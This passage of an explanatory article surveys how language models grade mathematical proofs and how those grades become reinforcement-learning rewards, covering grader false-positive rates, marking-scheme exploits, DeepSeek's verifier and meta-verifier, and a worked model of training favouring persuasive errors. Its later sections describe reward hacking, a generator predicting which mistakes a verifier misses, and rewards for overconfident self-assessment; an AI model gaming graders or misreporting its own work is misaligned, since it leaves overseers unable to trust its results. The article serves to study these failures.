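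*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), which studies models as judges in general rather than as graders of proofs, gives a formula for this effect. The formula lets the chance of a correct vote vary from case to case, so that graders tend to fail on the same hard cases. If three graders are each right 85% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 86% when their votes have a correlation of 0.5.

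Models also have trouble grading their own proofs. In the Open Proof Corpus experiments, four models both wrote and graded proofs, and three of them graded their own less accurately than the others'. OpenAI's o3 graded 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, a lower share than for any other model's proofs. Ma and colleagues measured whether models score their own proofs too high, which accuracy alone doesn't show. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high on average, but it scored o3's proofs about right. In the same test, o3 scored its own proofs slightly too low.

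Most of these models are from 2025. Grayzel (2026) tested newer ones in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* to see whether a grader needs to be expensive. He gave each model a reference solution and counted a proof as right if a human expert had given it at least 6 out of 7. GPT-OSS-120B, a small open model, agreed with the experts on 87.5% of 200 proofs, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These differences are too small to mean much. Grading all 200 cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Claude Opus 4.7.

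Grayzel then ran three cheap models on a full set of 1,000 proofs and compared ways of combining their verdicts. His figures for precision (the share of accepted proofs that are right) and recall (the share of right proofs accepted) are enough to work out the false-positive rates:

| Grader | Accuracy | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 81% | 10% |
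| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 89% | 18% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 95% | 28% |
| Majority of the three | 86.3% | 91% | 16% |
| All three must accept | 87.9% | 78% | 7% |
| Reject everything | 65.9% | 0% | 0% |

The majority vote and the unanimous vote have nearly the same accuracy, but the majority vote accepts more than twice as many wrong proofs. Grayzel noticed the unanimous vote's advantage only while analysing the results, so he checked it on 600 proofs he had not used in any exploration. He had predicted that the unanimous vote would have the best accuracy. It didn't, but it again accepted fewer wrong proofs. Someone choosing a grader for training by its accuracy could easily pick one that accepts more wrong proofs.

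The "wrong" proofs here include some that are nearly right, which experts scored 4 or 5. Even so, the experts had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three models accepted. Three different models miss the same errors less often than one model asked three times, but it still happens.

### Models giving partial credit

The 1,000 proofs that Grayzel used come from IMO-GradingBench. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, built it from human grades that Google DeepMind had collected while developing its gold-medal model. They sorted the scores into four classes (correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect) and chose roughly equal numbers of proofs from each, so a random guess would be right about a quarter of the time. The models received only the problem and the proof, and the best one, o3, chose the right class 54.0% of the time.

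The same team built an automatic grader, ProofAutoGrader, whose results look far better. Its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with human scores on hard problems and 0.96 on easier ones, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The results look better partly because ProofAutoGrader had a reference solution and grading guidelines, and partly because the correlations compare averages. Each data point is one model's average score over 30 problems, so a score two points too high on one proof cancels out a score two points too low on another. Averages are fine for ranking models, but training rewards individual proofs.

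*Hyperagents* (2026) reports that ProofAutoGrader marked 98 of the almost correct proofs as correct and only 27 as incorrect. The paper's system, which rewrites its own code to do better at a task, produced a grader that marked 70 almost correct proofs as correct, but this grader also recognised fewer of the correct proofs. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) cautions that the automatic grader can be less accurate on AI-written proofs, and treats expert grading as the standard. People regraded some of the proofs written by that paper's system, and the paper treats a gap between the two sets of grades as a possible sign of reward hacking.

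A model can tell right from wrong nine times in ten and still be poor at giving partial credit. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that this is because finding one fatal error is enough to reject a proof, whereas scoring an unfinished proof means judging how far it is from complete. A model may be unable to judge that if it can't complete the argument itself. Their tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro fit this explanation. It scored good proofs fairly well but gave too many points to proofs that deserved between 0 and 4. On the MathArena proofs, it came within one point of the human grade only 32% of the time, while always guessing the most common grade would have done so 56% of the time.

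### University mathematics

Most of these benchmarks use olympiad problems, which have short solutions and a long tradition of marking schemes. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) instead built *QEDBENCH* from 272 problems in ten fields, at the level of advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Five models attempted each problem. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs, with two experts on each problem where possible and a third to settle disagreements. Seven models then graded the same proofs. One of these models, Gemini 3.0 Pro, had also written some of them. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allowed small gaps in the writing but not in the logic.

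The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts had failed. A grader this lenient would be a poor source of rewards, since a wrong proof would usually get the same reward as a right one.

DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, the closest of the seven graders to the experts' 67.7%, but its errors in the two directions partly cancelled out. Out of 1,000 proofs with the same mix, it would reject about 83 of the 677 right ones and accept about 128 of the 323 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 39.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues consider the strongest grader of the seven, still accepted 38.0% of the wrong proofs.

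These rates are several times higher than those on olympiad proofs, and the different mathematics may not be the only cause. Grayzel's models had reference solutions, and the failing proofs in QEDBench include many near misses, whose one or two subtle gaps are harder to catch than the faults of a proof that plainly makes no progress. But a model in training will also produce many near misses.

Leniency also varied by field. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct an object and check that it works, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 too high on average and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored them about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues think that experts in that field accepted standard steps without comment, while the models deducted points when they weren't written out. A model trained on such grades would get misleading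 rewards in both fields, but it would be rewarded for being wrong only in combinatorics.

Gonzalez and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter marking scheme, which penalised advanced theorems that a student had not derived. This barely changed the correlation with the experts' scores (0.69 to 0.67) or the average error (0.13 to 0.14). They conclude that a model's own standard of rigour largely overrides its instructions. But the experts had graded by the more permissive scheme, so a model that followed the stricter one would not necessarily have agreed with them more.

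### What fools graders

Language models usually present their wrong proofs as complete, so a grader can't tell from the tone that a proof is wrong. *The Open Proof Corpus* reports that in more than 1,700 wrong solutions, the model admitted that it could not solve the problem in only 114, and all but five of those came from o3.

Presentation alone has some influence on grades. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave slightly higher scores to QEDBench proofs with more mathematical typesetting, though the correlations were only about 0.16. GPT-5.2 Pro did not. To find out why their grader was unreliable on some proofs, Ma and colleagues read 50 of them. When its grade was too high, the grader had often given credit for following the outline of the marking scheme or for using advanced methods, even though a central claim was false. It also treated fatal errors as missing details.

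A marking scheme can make this worse. Ospanov and colleagues describe a wrong geometry proof from Trojan-Bench that experts scored 2 out of 7. The model Kimi-K2.5 graded it 16 times given only the problem and the proof, and the scores averaged 1.94. The model found several faults, including a claim that four points form a rectangle when in general they don't. When it was also given the marking scheme and a reference solution, it gave the same proof 7 points all 16 times. One item on the scheme awarded points for proving that a certain point is the centre of a certain circle. The wrong proof claims this, and the model gave it the points, although it had rejected the argument for the claim when grading without the scheme.

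Ospanov and colleagues found the same pattern in several smaller models and offer a plausible explanation. A wrong proof that attempts the steps described in a marking scheme contains most of the same words as the scheme, so a weak grader can match the words without checking the reasoning. The scheme also splits the grading into separate items, even though an error in an early step may invalidate everything after it. In one case, GPT-5 mini wrote that a later step relied on a definition it had just rejected, but still gave the step partial credit.

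According to the study, stronger graders such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 take an early error into account when they grade later items in the marking scheme, and they use the scheme as extra context for their own reading of the proof. This seems to overstate how well strong graders do in general. In another part of the study, Google's Gemini 3 Pro graded a proof that experts had scored 0 because it began with a broken definition. The model took off points for the definition but gave full credit for the steps built on it, and most often gave the proof a 6.

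Even so, taking marking schemes away would be a mistake. In Trojan-Bench itself, the 14 models that Ospanov and colleagues compared had a QWK about 0.06 higher on average with the scheme and reference solution than without them. No model exceeded 0.53 without them. Ma and colleagues found larger gains for all six models they tried. With neither document, o3 was off by 1.68 points on average and scored proofs 0.92 points too high overall. It was most generous to proofs worth 0 to 2 points, where overscoring does the most harm, giving them an extra 1.7 points. With both documents, its average error fell to 0.96 and the overall bias vanished. The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution did.

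Part of this gain comes from showing the grader the experts' own grading scheme. When Ma and colleagues replaced it with a newly generated scheme for the same problem, agreement with the experts fell. RefGrader, a system built by Mahdavi and colleagues, doesn't rely on an existing scheme. Before grading, it collects several reference solutions, finds those closest to the candidate's approach, breaks them into steps and divides the 7 points among the steps. Its scores agreed with human scores better than the same model's did when it graded in a single pass.

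A reference solution matters less for a plain right-or-wrong verdict, at least to a strong grader. In the Open Proof Corpus experiments, adding one lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points but raised an 8-billion-parameter model's by 4.7. Grayzel similarly found that cheap models kept up with expensive ones when they had reference solutions. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested models without reference solutions, using instructions such as to read from the beginning and stop at the first bad step. Grayzel reports that the cheap models were about 10% less accurate in that test. A reference solution supplies some of the mathematics that a weak grader can't do for itself, but new research problems don't have one.

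Repeated grading did not reduce Gemini 3 Pro's over-scoring. On the 48 Trojan-Bench proofs, its scores were on average 1.35 points too high with one attempt per proof and 1.38 too high with a vote among 16 attempts, which all agreed on 38 of the proofs. Ospanov and colleagues cut the average over-scoring to 0.34 points by having the model write the best case it could for each possible score from 0 to 7, then rate how well each case held up against the proof. The procedure returned more often to cases that looked promising or had few ratings. On one proof that experts had scored 5, all 16 ordinary attempts gave 7, and one of them dismissed a real algebraic error as a copying mistake. The new procedure rated the cases for 5 and 7 equally convincing, and it gave the proof 5 only because it breaks ties by choosing the lower score.

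## How does a grade on a proof become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a training run produces too many proofs for people to read. Developers therefore have a model grade them, and much of the work goes into making its grades good enough to train on. The two best documented recipes are DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, and QED-Nano, from April 2026.

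### DeepSeek's verifier

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website popular with olympiad competitors. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs, which tended to be short and full of mistakes, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound logic but minor errors or missing details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or a critical gap.

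The verifier was trained on these scores. It reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults it finds, and gives its own score. Its reward is 1 minus the gap between its score and the expert's, or zero if its output doesn't follow the required format.

A verifier can therefore earn full marks even if it invents the faults it reports. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reach the right verdict for poor reasons. They had experts analyse 888 proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems, and asked eleven models to judge the same proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when its reasons also had to match the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on wrong or incomplete reasons.

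### Meta-verification

To avoid rewarding the verifier for invented faults, DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults in an analysis exist and whether they justify the verdict. Experts scored a set of the verifier's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier was trained to predict those scores. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0. A verifier that also gives it 0 but invents every fault used to receive a reward of 1, and now receives 0. If only some of the faults are invented, it receives 0.5.

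On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But training had pushed the verifier towards analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, so some rise was to be expected even if the analyses had improved less than the ratings did.

The meta-verifier's instructions also limit it to examining the faults that an analysis reports. If an analysis reports none, the meta-verifier must accept it as reasonable, "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. Meta-verification therefore discourages invented faults but does not address missed ones.

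The verifier's only incentive to catch faults is matching the expert's score, and experts miss faults too. The figures from *The Open Proof Corpus* suggest that an expert accepts around 9% of wrong proofs, or somewhat more. Suppose an expert overlooks an error and gives the proof 1. A verifier that approves the proof then earns the full reward, while one that finds the error and gives 0 earns nothing, however good its analysis.

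Kong and colleagues trained a verifier with a stricter kind of meta-verification. Their meta-verifier compares each analysis with one that an expert wrote for the same proof, so the verifier's reward falls if it misses a fault that the expert found. The verifier still gets no reward for finding a fault that the expert missed. This method takes more work, because the experts have to read every proof to the end, explain what is wrong, and separate fatal errors from ones that are easy to repair. The team used about 2,000 of these expert annotations.

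### The generator's reward

DeepSeek's proof-writing model, called the generator, starts as a copy of the trained verifier, so it has learned to grade proofs before it trains to write them. The simplest reward for the generator would be the verifier's score. But when Shao and colleagues asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

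They therefore made it end every response with a self-assessment, in the same format as the verifier's analyses, and split the reward:

reward = 0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (reward for the self-assessment)

The reward for the self-assessment is 1 minus the gap between the generator's score and the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verification score. Here is what the generator earns in four cases, assuming that any faults it reports are real:

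| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | For the proof | For the self-assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |

In the first two rows, the verifier has correctly identified a proof as flawed. The generator receives a reward of 0.24 if it acknowledges the flaw and zero if it rates the same proof as perfect. A correct proof receives about four times as much as an acknowledged flaw, so the reward gives the generator no incentive to stop early and submit a proof it reports as flawed.

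The last two rows can also describe a flawed proof that the verifier has wrongly accepted. In that case, the generator receives 1.00 for calling the proof perfect and only 0.76 for pointing out the error. The formula rewards agreement with the verifier, so it rewards honesty only when the verifier is right.

The formula doesn't reward expressing doubt, either. Suppose the generator estimates that its proof has a 60% chance of getting a 1 from the verifier and a 40% chance of getting a 0. Claiming that the proof is perfect, with a score of 1, earns 60% of the self-assessment reward on average, more than the 50% for a score of 0.5 or the 40% for a score of 0.

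*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA trained a model for the 2026 olympiad. NVIDIA largely copied DeepSeek's reward, but raised the weight on the proof's grade from 0.76 to 1 and cut the weight on the model's honest assessment of its own proof from 0.24 to 0.

### "Explicitly aware of its reward function"

Shao and colleagues write that their method makes the model "explicitly aware of its reward function", so it can maximise the reward by deliberate reasoning instead of blind trial and error. In practice, the generator's instructions contain the marking rules. They tell the model that it already knows how to grade its own work and that it should keep fixing faults until it can make no further progress. They also include a warning: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

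This mostly seems like a sensible way to teach mathematics. Students who know what the examiner wants can find the gaps in their work before they hand it in, and these marking rules require rigour. In DeepSeek's tests, proofs improved as the model revised them. The researchers ran 32 separate chains of revision, each with up to eight attempts, on each of 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist. The average score given by DeepSeek's own verifier rose substantially with the number of attempts.

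The danger is that a model able to predict the verifier's score can, in principle, also predict which mistakes the verifier will let through. With trial and error, it would have to find them by chance. The verifier is fitted to experts' scores, so in learning to predict it, the generator may also learn about the experts.

The generator could also give full marks to a wrong proof without any deception. It began as a copy of the verifier, so the two probably miss many of the same errors. The generator could then look for faults as instructed and find none.

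The instructions also call for a solution that is "exceptionally comprehensive and easy-to-follow". The marking rules have no criterion for how easy a proof is to follow, although they require each step to be clearly demonstrated.

### Labels without experts

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and the experts needed longer to find them. Shao and colleagues first gave the experts the verifier's list of possible faults, then automated the labelling altogether.

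In the automatic version, the verifier reads each new proof many times. Whenever a reading reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks the report several times, and the report is confirmed if most of the checks agree with it. If enough confirmed readings give the lowest score, the proof gets that score as its label. If no reading finds a confirmed fault, the label is 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks.

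The method relies on faults being easier to confirm than to find. It should work well for an error that the verifier catches only occasionally, since once one reading finds the error, others can confirm it. But if the verifier never catches a certain kind of error, proofs with that error get the label 1, and the next verifier trains on them as examples of correct proofs. Expert labels might have corrected this.

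Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, kept people involved but had them check only a sample of the proofs. The researchers collected five verdicts on each proof from three models and kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. They then sorted these proofs into batches by the source of the problem, the prompt and the model that wrote them, and had people check a sample from each batch. If people disagreed with the models too often, the researchers discarded the batch. They kept 18 of the 30 batches checked, with an average agreement of 94.3% between people and models. The checking took under 100 hours, compared with at least 1,200 for marking everything by hand. The 94.3% is somewhat inflated because the proofs on which the models disagreed, which were probably the hardest to judge, had already been removed.

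When the same team rewarded a verifier only for its verdict, training sometimes reinforced garbled analyses, because even a verifier that guesses is right about half the time. Once repeated phrases and abrupt conclusions became noticeable, the verifier often collapsed within five to ten training steps. The researchers added another model that withheld the reward from garbled text. This model checks only whether an analysis reads normally, so a fluent analysis with invented faults could still earn the reward.

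They also found that training can make a verifier more lenient. Untrained verifiers tend to accept proofs, and accepting a proof takes fewer words than explaining what is wrong with it. The usual training formula gives each word of a short response more weight, which strengthens this tendency. Yang and colleagues changed the weighting to counteract the bias.

### QED-Nano's borrowed graders

QED-Nano has 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, while DeepSeekMath-V2 has 685 billion. No expert graded proofs for QED-Nano's training. Qu and colleagues started with a small model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and trained it to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. Training on 4,300 correct proofs, one per problem, gave the best starting point for reinforcement learning. Imitation also taught the model to produce text that looked like a long proof but sometimes lacked the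 content of one, and it sometimes repeated itself for hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Reinforcement learning later shortened its responses.

For that stage, the team assembled about 5,000 olympiad-style problems and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write a marking scheme for each. One scheme gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it eventually repeats. It also lists claims that earn nothing without support and caps certain incomplete solutions at 5 points. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, applied these schemes to grade proofs during training.

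The researchers chose this grader by comparing candidates against two sets of existing grades. They first tested five sets of instructions for GPT-OSS-20B on 438 solutions that people had marked for MathArena. The model's average error was 1.56 points with the simplest instructions and 1.21 with instructions that insisted on the marking scheme. The researchers then compared two models against Gemini 3 Pro's grades for solutions to 60 of the training problems. GPT-OSS-20B was off by 1.19 points and GPT-OSS-120B by 1.16, so they chose the smaller model, which was cheaper and faster. Also giving it a reference solution made its grades slightly less accurate.

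An error of about 1.2 points out of 7 seems large when every score affects the model, but it is measured by comparing attempts at the same problem, because training uses the scores that way.

### Scoring attempts against one another

DeepSeekMath-V2 and QED-Nano both use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples several attempts at the same problem and subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. The result is called the attempt's *advantage*. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

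In the earlier example of 16 attempts, suppose the 15 that stall score 1 and the one with the unjustified appeal to symmetry scores 7. The average is 22 ÷ 16 = 1.375, so the 15 each have an advantage of −0.375 and the other has an advantage of 5.625. If the grader took a point off every attempt, the scores would be 0 and 6, but the advantages would be the same. A grader's leniency or harshness therefore mostly cancels out, which is why Qu and colleagues compared advantages instead of raw scores.

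Leniency towards only some of the attempts doesn't cancel out. If the grader had noticed the bad symmetry argument and given that proof a 1 like the others, all sixteen advantages would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. As it is, everything the model learns from the problem comes from the grader's mistake. If all sixteen attempts contained the same error and the grader never deducted marks for it, the error would not affect the advantages.

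A grader that is lenient on every proof can still do harm, because the scale stops at 7. If it gives full marks to both right and wrong proofs, training rewards them equally.

The same arithmetic explains why developers choose problems of medium difficulty. Moshkov and colleagues kept 9,597 problems that their model had solved in one, two or three of four tries, as judged by a DeepSeek model. They then sampled 16 attempts at each, as Qu and colleagues did.

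Some developers deliberately make the grader harsh. In Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, an overlapping team from Shanghai AI Laboratory trained a model to solve textbook exercises while consulting the textbook. The model GLM-5.2 compared each proof with a reference solution that the writer could not see. It did this eight times, and the proof earned +1 if all eight readings accepted it and −1 otherwise. (Successful attempts that used the textbook also earned a bonus.)

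Such a rule rejects many correct proofs. If each of the eight readings wrongly rejects a correct proof 5% of the time, independently of the others, only 0.95⁸, or 66%, of correct proofs earn the +1. Rejecting correct proofs wastes effort, but it is probably better than accepting wrong ones. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports small experiments on rule-based permissions, where a program can determine exactly whether the reasoning is right. Models in training exploited the lenient verifiers, while strict verifiers only weakened the training signal. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved proofs.

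### Where human judgment comes in

DeepSeek's recipe explicitly uses human judgment. Experts scored the proofs used to train the verifier and the analyses used to train the meta-verifier. Automatic labels later replaced the experts' scores, but the models that produced those labels had learned from the experts.

Human judgment is harder to spot in QED-Nano's recipe. The model began by imitating DeepSeekMath-V2, so it inherited some of the standards of DeepSeek's experts. Human grades from MathArena helped to select the instructions for its grader. The remaining judgments came from Gemini 3 Pro, whose grades Qu and colleagues trusted because they had found them consistent with human judgment. Gemini wrote the marking schemes, supplied half of the grades used to choose the training grader, and graded the finished model. If Gemini applies an unusual standard for what counts as a proof, none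 of these steps would reveal it.

A model can learn a grader's standards by imitation, without any grades being used as rewards. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained another NVIDIA model on about 816,000 examples from DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, roughly half proofs and half checks of proofs. The trained model scored 35 on the 2025 IMO. A former olympiad gold medalist on the team marked all its solutions except the one to Problem 2, which a model graded because it relied on so much coordinate geometry that a person would have struggled to check every step.

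| Recipe | What teaches the model to write proofs | Where people's judgment enters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Scores from a trained verifier | Experts score proofs and analyses in the early rounds |
| QED-Nano | Imitation, then scores from GPT-OSS-20B | Through DeepSeek's proofs, MathArena's grades and trust in Gemini |
| Kong and colleagues' textbook model | Eight readings by GLM-5.2 | Through the solutions used as references |
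| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Imitation of a DeepSeek model | Through whatever shaped that model |

A grader's labels can come from software instead of people. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes verifiers trained on 10,634 natural-language proofs in which Lean had labelled every step. On four of five benchmarks, they did better than verifiers trained on a well-known set of human labels, although some of the gain may come from differences in the kinds of reasoning the two sets contain. The paper suggests using such verifiers to provide rewards.

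### Checking an answer many times

Training is only part of how these systems get their results. DeepSeekMath-V2 checks its own proofs of a hard problem and keeps rewriting the best ones until one passes all 64 readings or it runs out of rounds. In each round, it pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight readings of that proof, preferring readings in which it found faults. It then writes a revised proof for each pair, which makes 512 new candidates.

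Requiring a proof to pass 64 readings filters out some errors much more reliably than others. If each reading independently has a 5% chance of catching a flaw, the proof passes all 64 with probability 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. With a 1% chance, it passes 53% of the time. If no reading can catch the flaw, the proof always passes. A larger search also gives more flawed proofs a chance to pass. If all 512 candidates in a round had a flaw that each reading had a 5% chance of catching, about 19 of them would pass.

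DeepSeek's results suggest that this rarely went wrong on contest problems. Every problem that experts counted as fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 readings. On the others, the model could usually identify the errors in its own attempt. In addition to its scores on the 2025 IMO and the 2024 Putnam (where the best human score was 90 out of 120), the model solved four of the six problems from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on a fifth. On a separate set of 60 olympiad-style problems, it beat Google DeepMind's gold-medal model on the easier half and was competitive on the harder half. DeepSeek's own experts marked its proofs for that comparison, while the benchmark's creators marked the other models' proofs.

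Moshkov and colleagues measured the errors such a filter makes. NVIDIA's system wrote 384 proofs of each problem in the opening round, and two versions of its model each read every proof eight times. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 readings gave it full marks. The team tested this rule and two looser ones on 300 proofs, many deliberately hard to judge. They counted a proof as correct if a jury of three models from other companies gave it 7 out of 7.

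| Readings that must give full marks | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| At least 14 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| At least 12 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

Rejecting four out of five right proofs is tolerable because a rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can improve it or submit it if nothing better turns up. Accepting a wrong proof is worse, because the search then ends. The two versions of the model also caught different errors. On its own, one version accepted eight wrong proofs, and the other rejected six of those.

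Developers can also change what each reading covers. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) proposes splitting a proof into short chunks and having a model focus on one chunk per reading. This caught more errors than repeated readings of the whole proof did using a similar amount of compute.

At the 2026 IMO, official graders gave NVIDIA's system 30 points, one more than it needed for gold. The four proofs that had passed all 16 readings each received full marks. No proof passed for Problems 3 and 6, so the system submitted its highest-ranked attempts, which earned one point each. The system's verifier and the outside jury had both estimated a total of about 32, because both gave those two attempts too much credit. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot the models share.

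Of the 300 proofs in the test, 25 passed all 16 readings. The jury gave 23 of these full marks, one a 6 and one a 0. The last proof got 0 because it rearranged some columns by assuming a symmetry that doesn't hold, and a counterexample refutes its answer. This mistake is the same sort as the unjustified "without loss of generality" in the first section. A third version of the model also read this proof eight times and gave it full marks every time.

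## Why might training on grades favour convincing mistakes?

A model that trains on grades gets better at earning them. The worry is that part of the improvement could come from wrong proofs that graders fail to catch. The argument has four premises:

1. Graders accept some wrong proofs.
2. Some of their errors are systematic, so certain kinds of wrong proof get through much more often than others.
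3. The model sometimes writes wrong proofs of those kinds.
4. When it does, those proofs earn more than its other attempts at the same problem.

If all four hold, training makes persuasive errors more common, at least for a while.

### Do the premises hold?

Graders sometimes accept wrong proofs. Measured false-positive rates range from under 10% for the strictest grading setups on olympiad problems to nearly 40% for a strong model on university mathematics.

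Some of these errors are also systematic. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect verifiers, calls an error random if its chance depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on some feature of the answer, such as its format. A model can learn to produce a feature that gets wrong answers accepted, but it can't make random errors happen more often. Kimi-K2.5 made a systematic error when it read a wrong geometry proof 16 times with the marking scheme and gave it full marks every time.

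The model also has to write such proofs occasionally, because training can only amplify what is already there. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive this from the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For any fixed property of a model's outputs, the equation gives

change in the average level of the trait = covariance between the trait and the factor by which training multiplies each output's probability

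If no output has the trait, its covariance with reward is zero and it can't spread. But a trait that earns no reward itself can spread if it tends to appear in outputs that do. In one experiment, researchers gave a small model multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a hint from another person, and rewarded only correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. A confident tone or a familiar outline could spread in the same way in proofs.

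Training on grades is most likely to favour convincing mistakes on hard problems. If the model nearly always gets stuck on a problem, a flawed proof that graders pass 60% of the time scores far above its average attempt, so training makes such proofs more common. If the model usually solves the problem, the same proof scores below average, and training makes such proofs rarer.

None of this requires an intent to deceive. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward seeking, in which a model reasons about what would score well. His example of hacking without seeking is a program that scored well in a boat-racing game by spinning in circles, though it had no concept of a reward.

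### A worked example

Suppose a model writes three kinds of proof. The grader accepts 95% of the correct ones, 5% of the plainly wrong ones and 60% of the persuasive errors. After each round, developers retrain the model to reproduce its accepted proofs in the proportions in which they passed. To get the new shares, multiply each kind's share by its acceptance rate, then rescale so that the shares add up to 100%:

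new share = (old share × acceptance rate) ÷ (sum of these products over all kinds)

The following figures are illustrative. On an easier problem, 10% of the proofs are correct, 85% are plainly wrong and 5% are persuasive errors. Out of 1,000 proofs, the grader accepts on average 95 correct ones, 42.5 plainly wrong ones and 30 persuasive errors, so 57% of the accepted proofs are correct. On a hard problem, only 0.1% of the proofs are correct at the start. The last column of the table shows how much of the model's current output the grader would accept.

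| | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasive errors | Grader accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problem, at the start | 10% | 85% | 5% | 17% |
| After 1 round | 57% | 25% | 18% | 66% |
| After 2 rounds | 82% | 2% | 16% | 88% |
| After 3 rounds | 89% | 0.1% | 11% | 91% |
| Hard problem, at the start | 0.1% | 94.9% | 5% | 8% |
| After 1 round | 1% | 61% | 38% | 27% |
| After 2 rounds | 4% | 11% | 85% | 55% |
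| After 3 rounds | 7% | 1% | 92% | 62% |

On the easier problem, training raises accuracy from 10% to 89%, but it also raises the share of mistakes that are persuasive from about 6% to 99%. The grader's false-positive rate therefore rises from 8% to 59%, although the grader has not changed. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar drift, measured without any training against the grader. As the model writing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17%.

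On the hard problem, the share of correct proofs has grown seventyfold, but persuasive errors still outnumber them by more than twelve to one. The share of persuasive errors keeps growing as long as the grader accepts less than 60% of what the model writes. This growth lasts one round on the easier problem and three on the hard one.

After that, correct proofs slowly catch up. Each round multiplies the ratio of correct proofs to persuasive errors by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.58. The hard problem starts with fifty persuasive errors for every correct proof, so correct proofs don't outnumber them until the ninth round.

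Correct proofs never overtake persuasive errors if the grader accepts both equally often. The ratio then stays at one to fifty, and training ends with about 2% correct proofs and 98% persuasive errors. The outcome is worse if the grader prefers the errors, which could happen if a correct proof loses marks for a skipped step while a wrong one that follows the marking scheme item by item does not. Suppose the grader accepts 97% of persuasive errors on the easier problem. Correct proofs then rise to 65% after three rounds before declining. Persuasive errors are ahead by round 34, even though the grader's acceptance rate has gone up in every round.

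### What theory adds

Researchers knew of this rise and fall before anyone trained models on graded proofs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes the standard example, a 2023 study of reward models by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. Reward models are networks trained to predict what people prefer. As another model is trained to score well on a reward model, its score can keep rising while an independent measure of quality first improves and then gets worse. Wahi also points out that an imperfect score need not cause this, since uniform leniency doesn't change how answers rank. The harm comes from errors that favour something the model being trained can produce, and selecting high-scoring answers is enough to find those errors.

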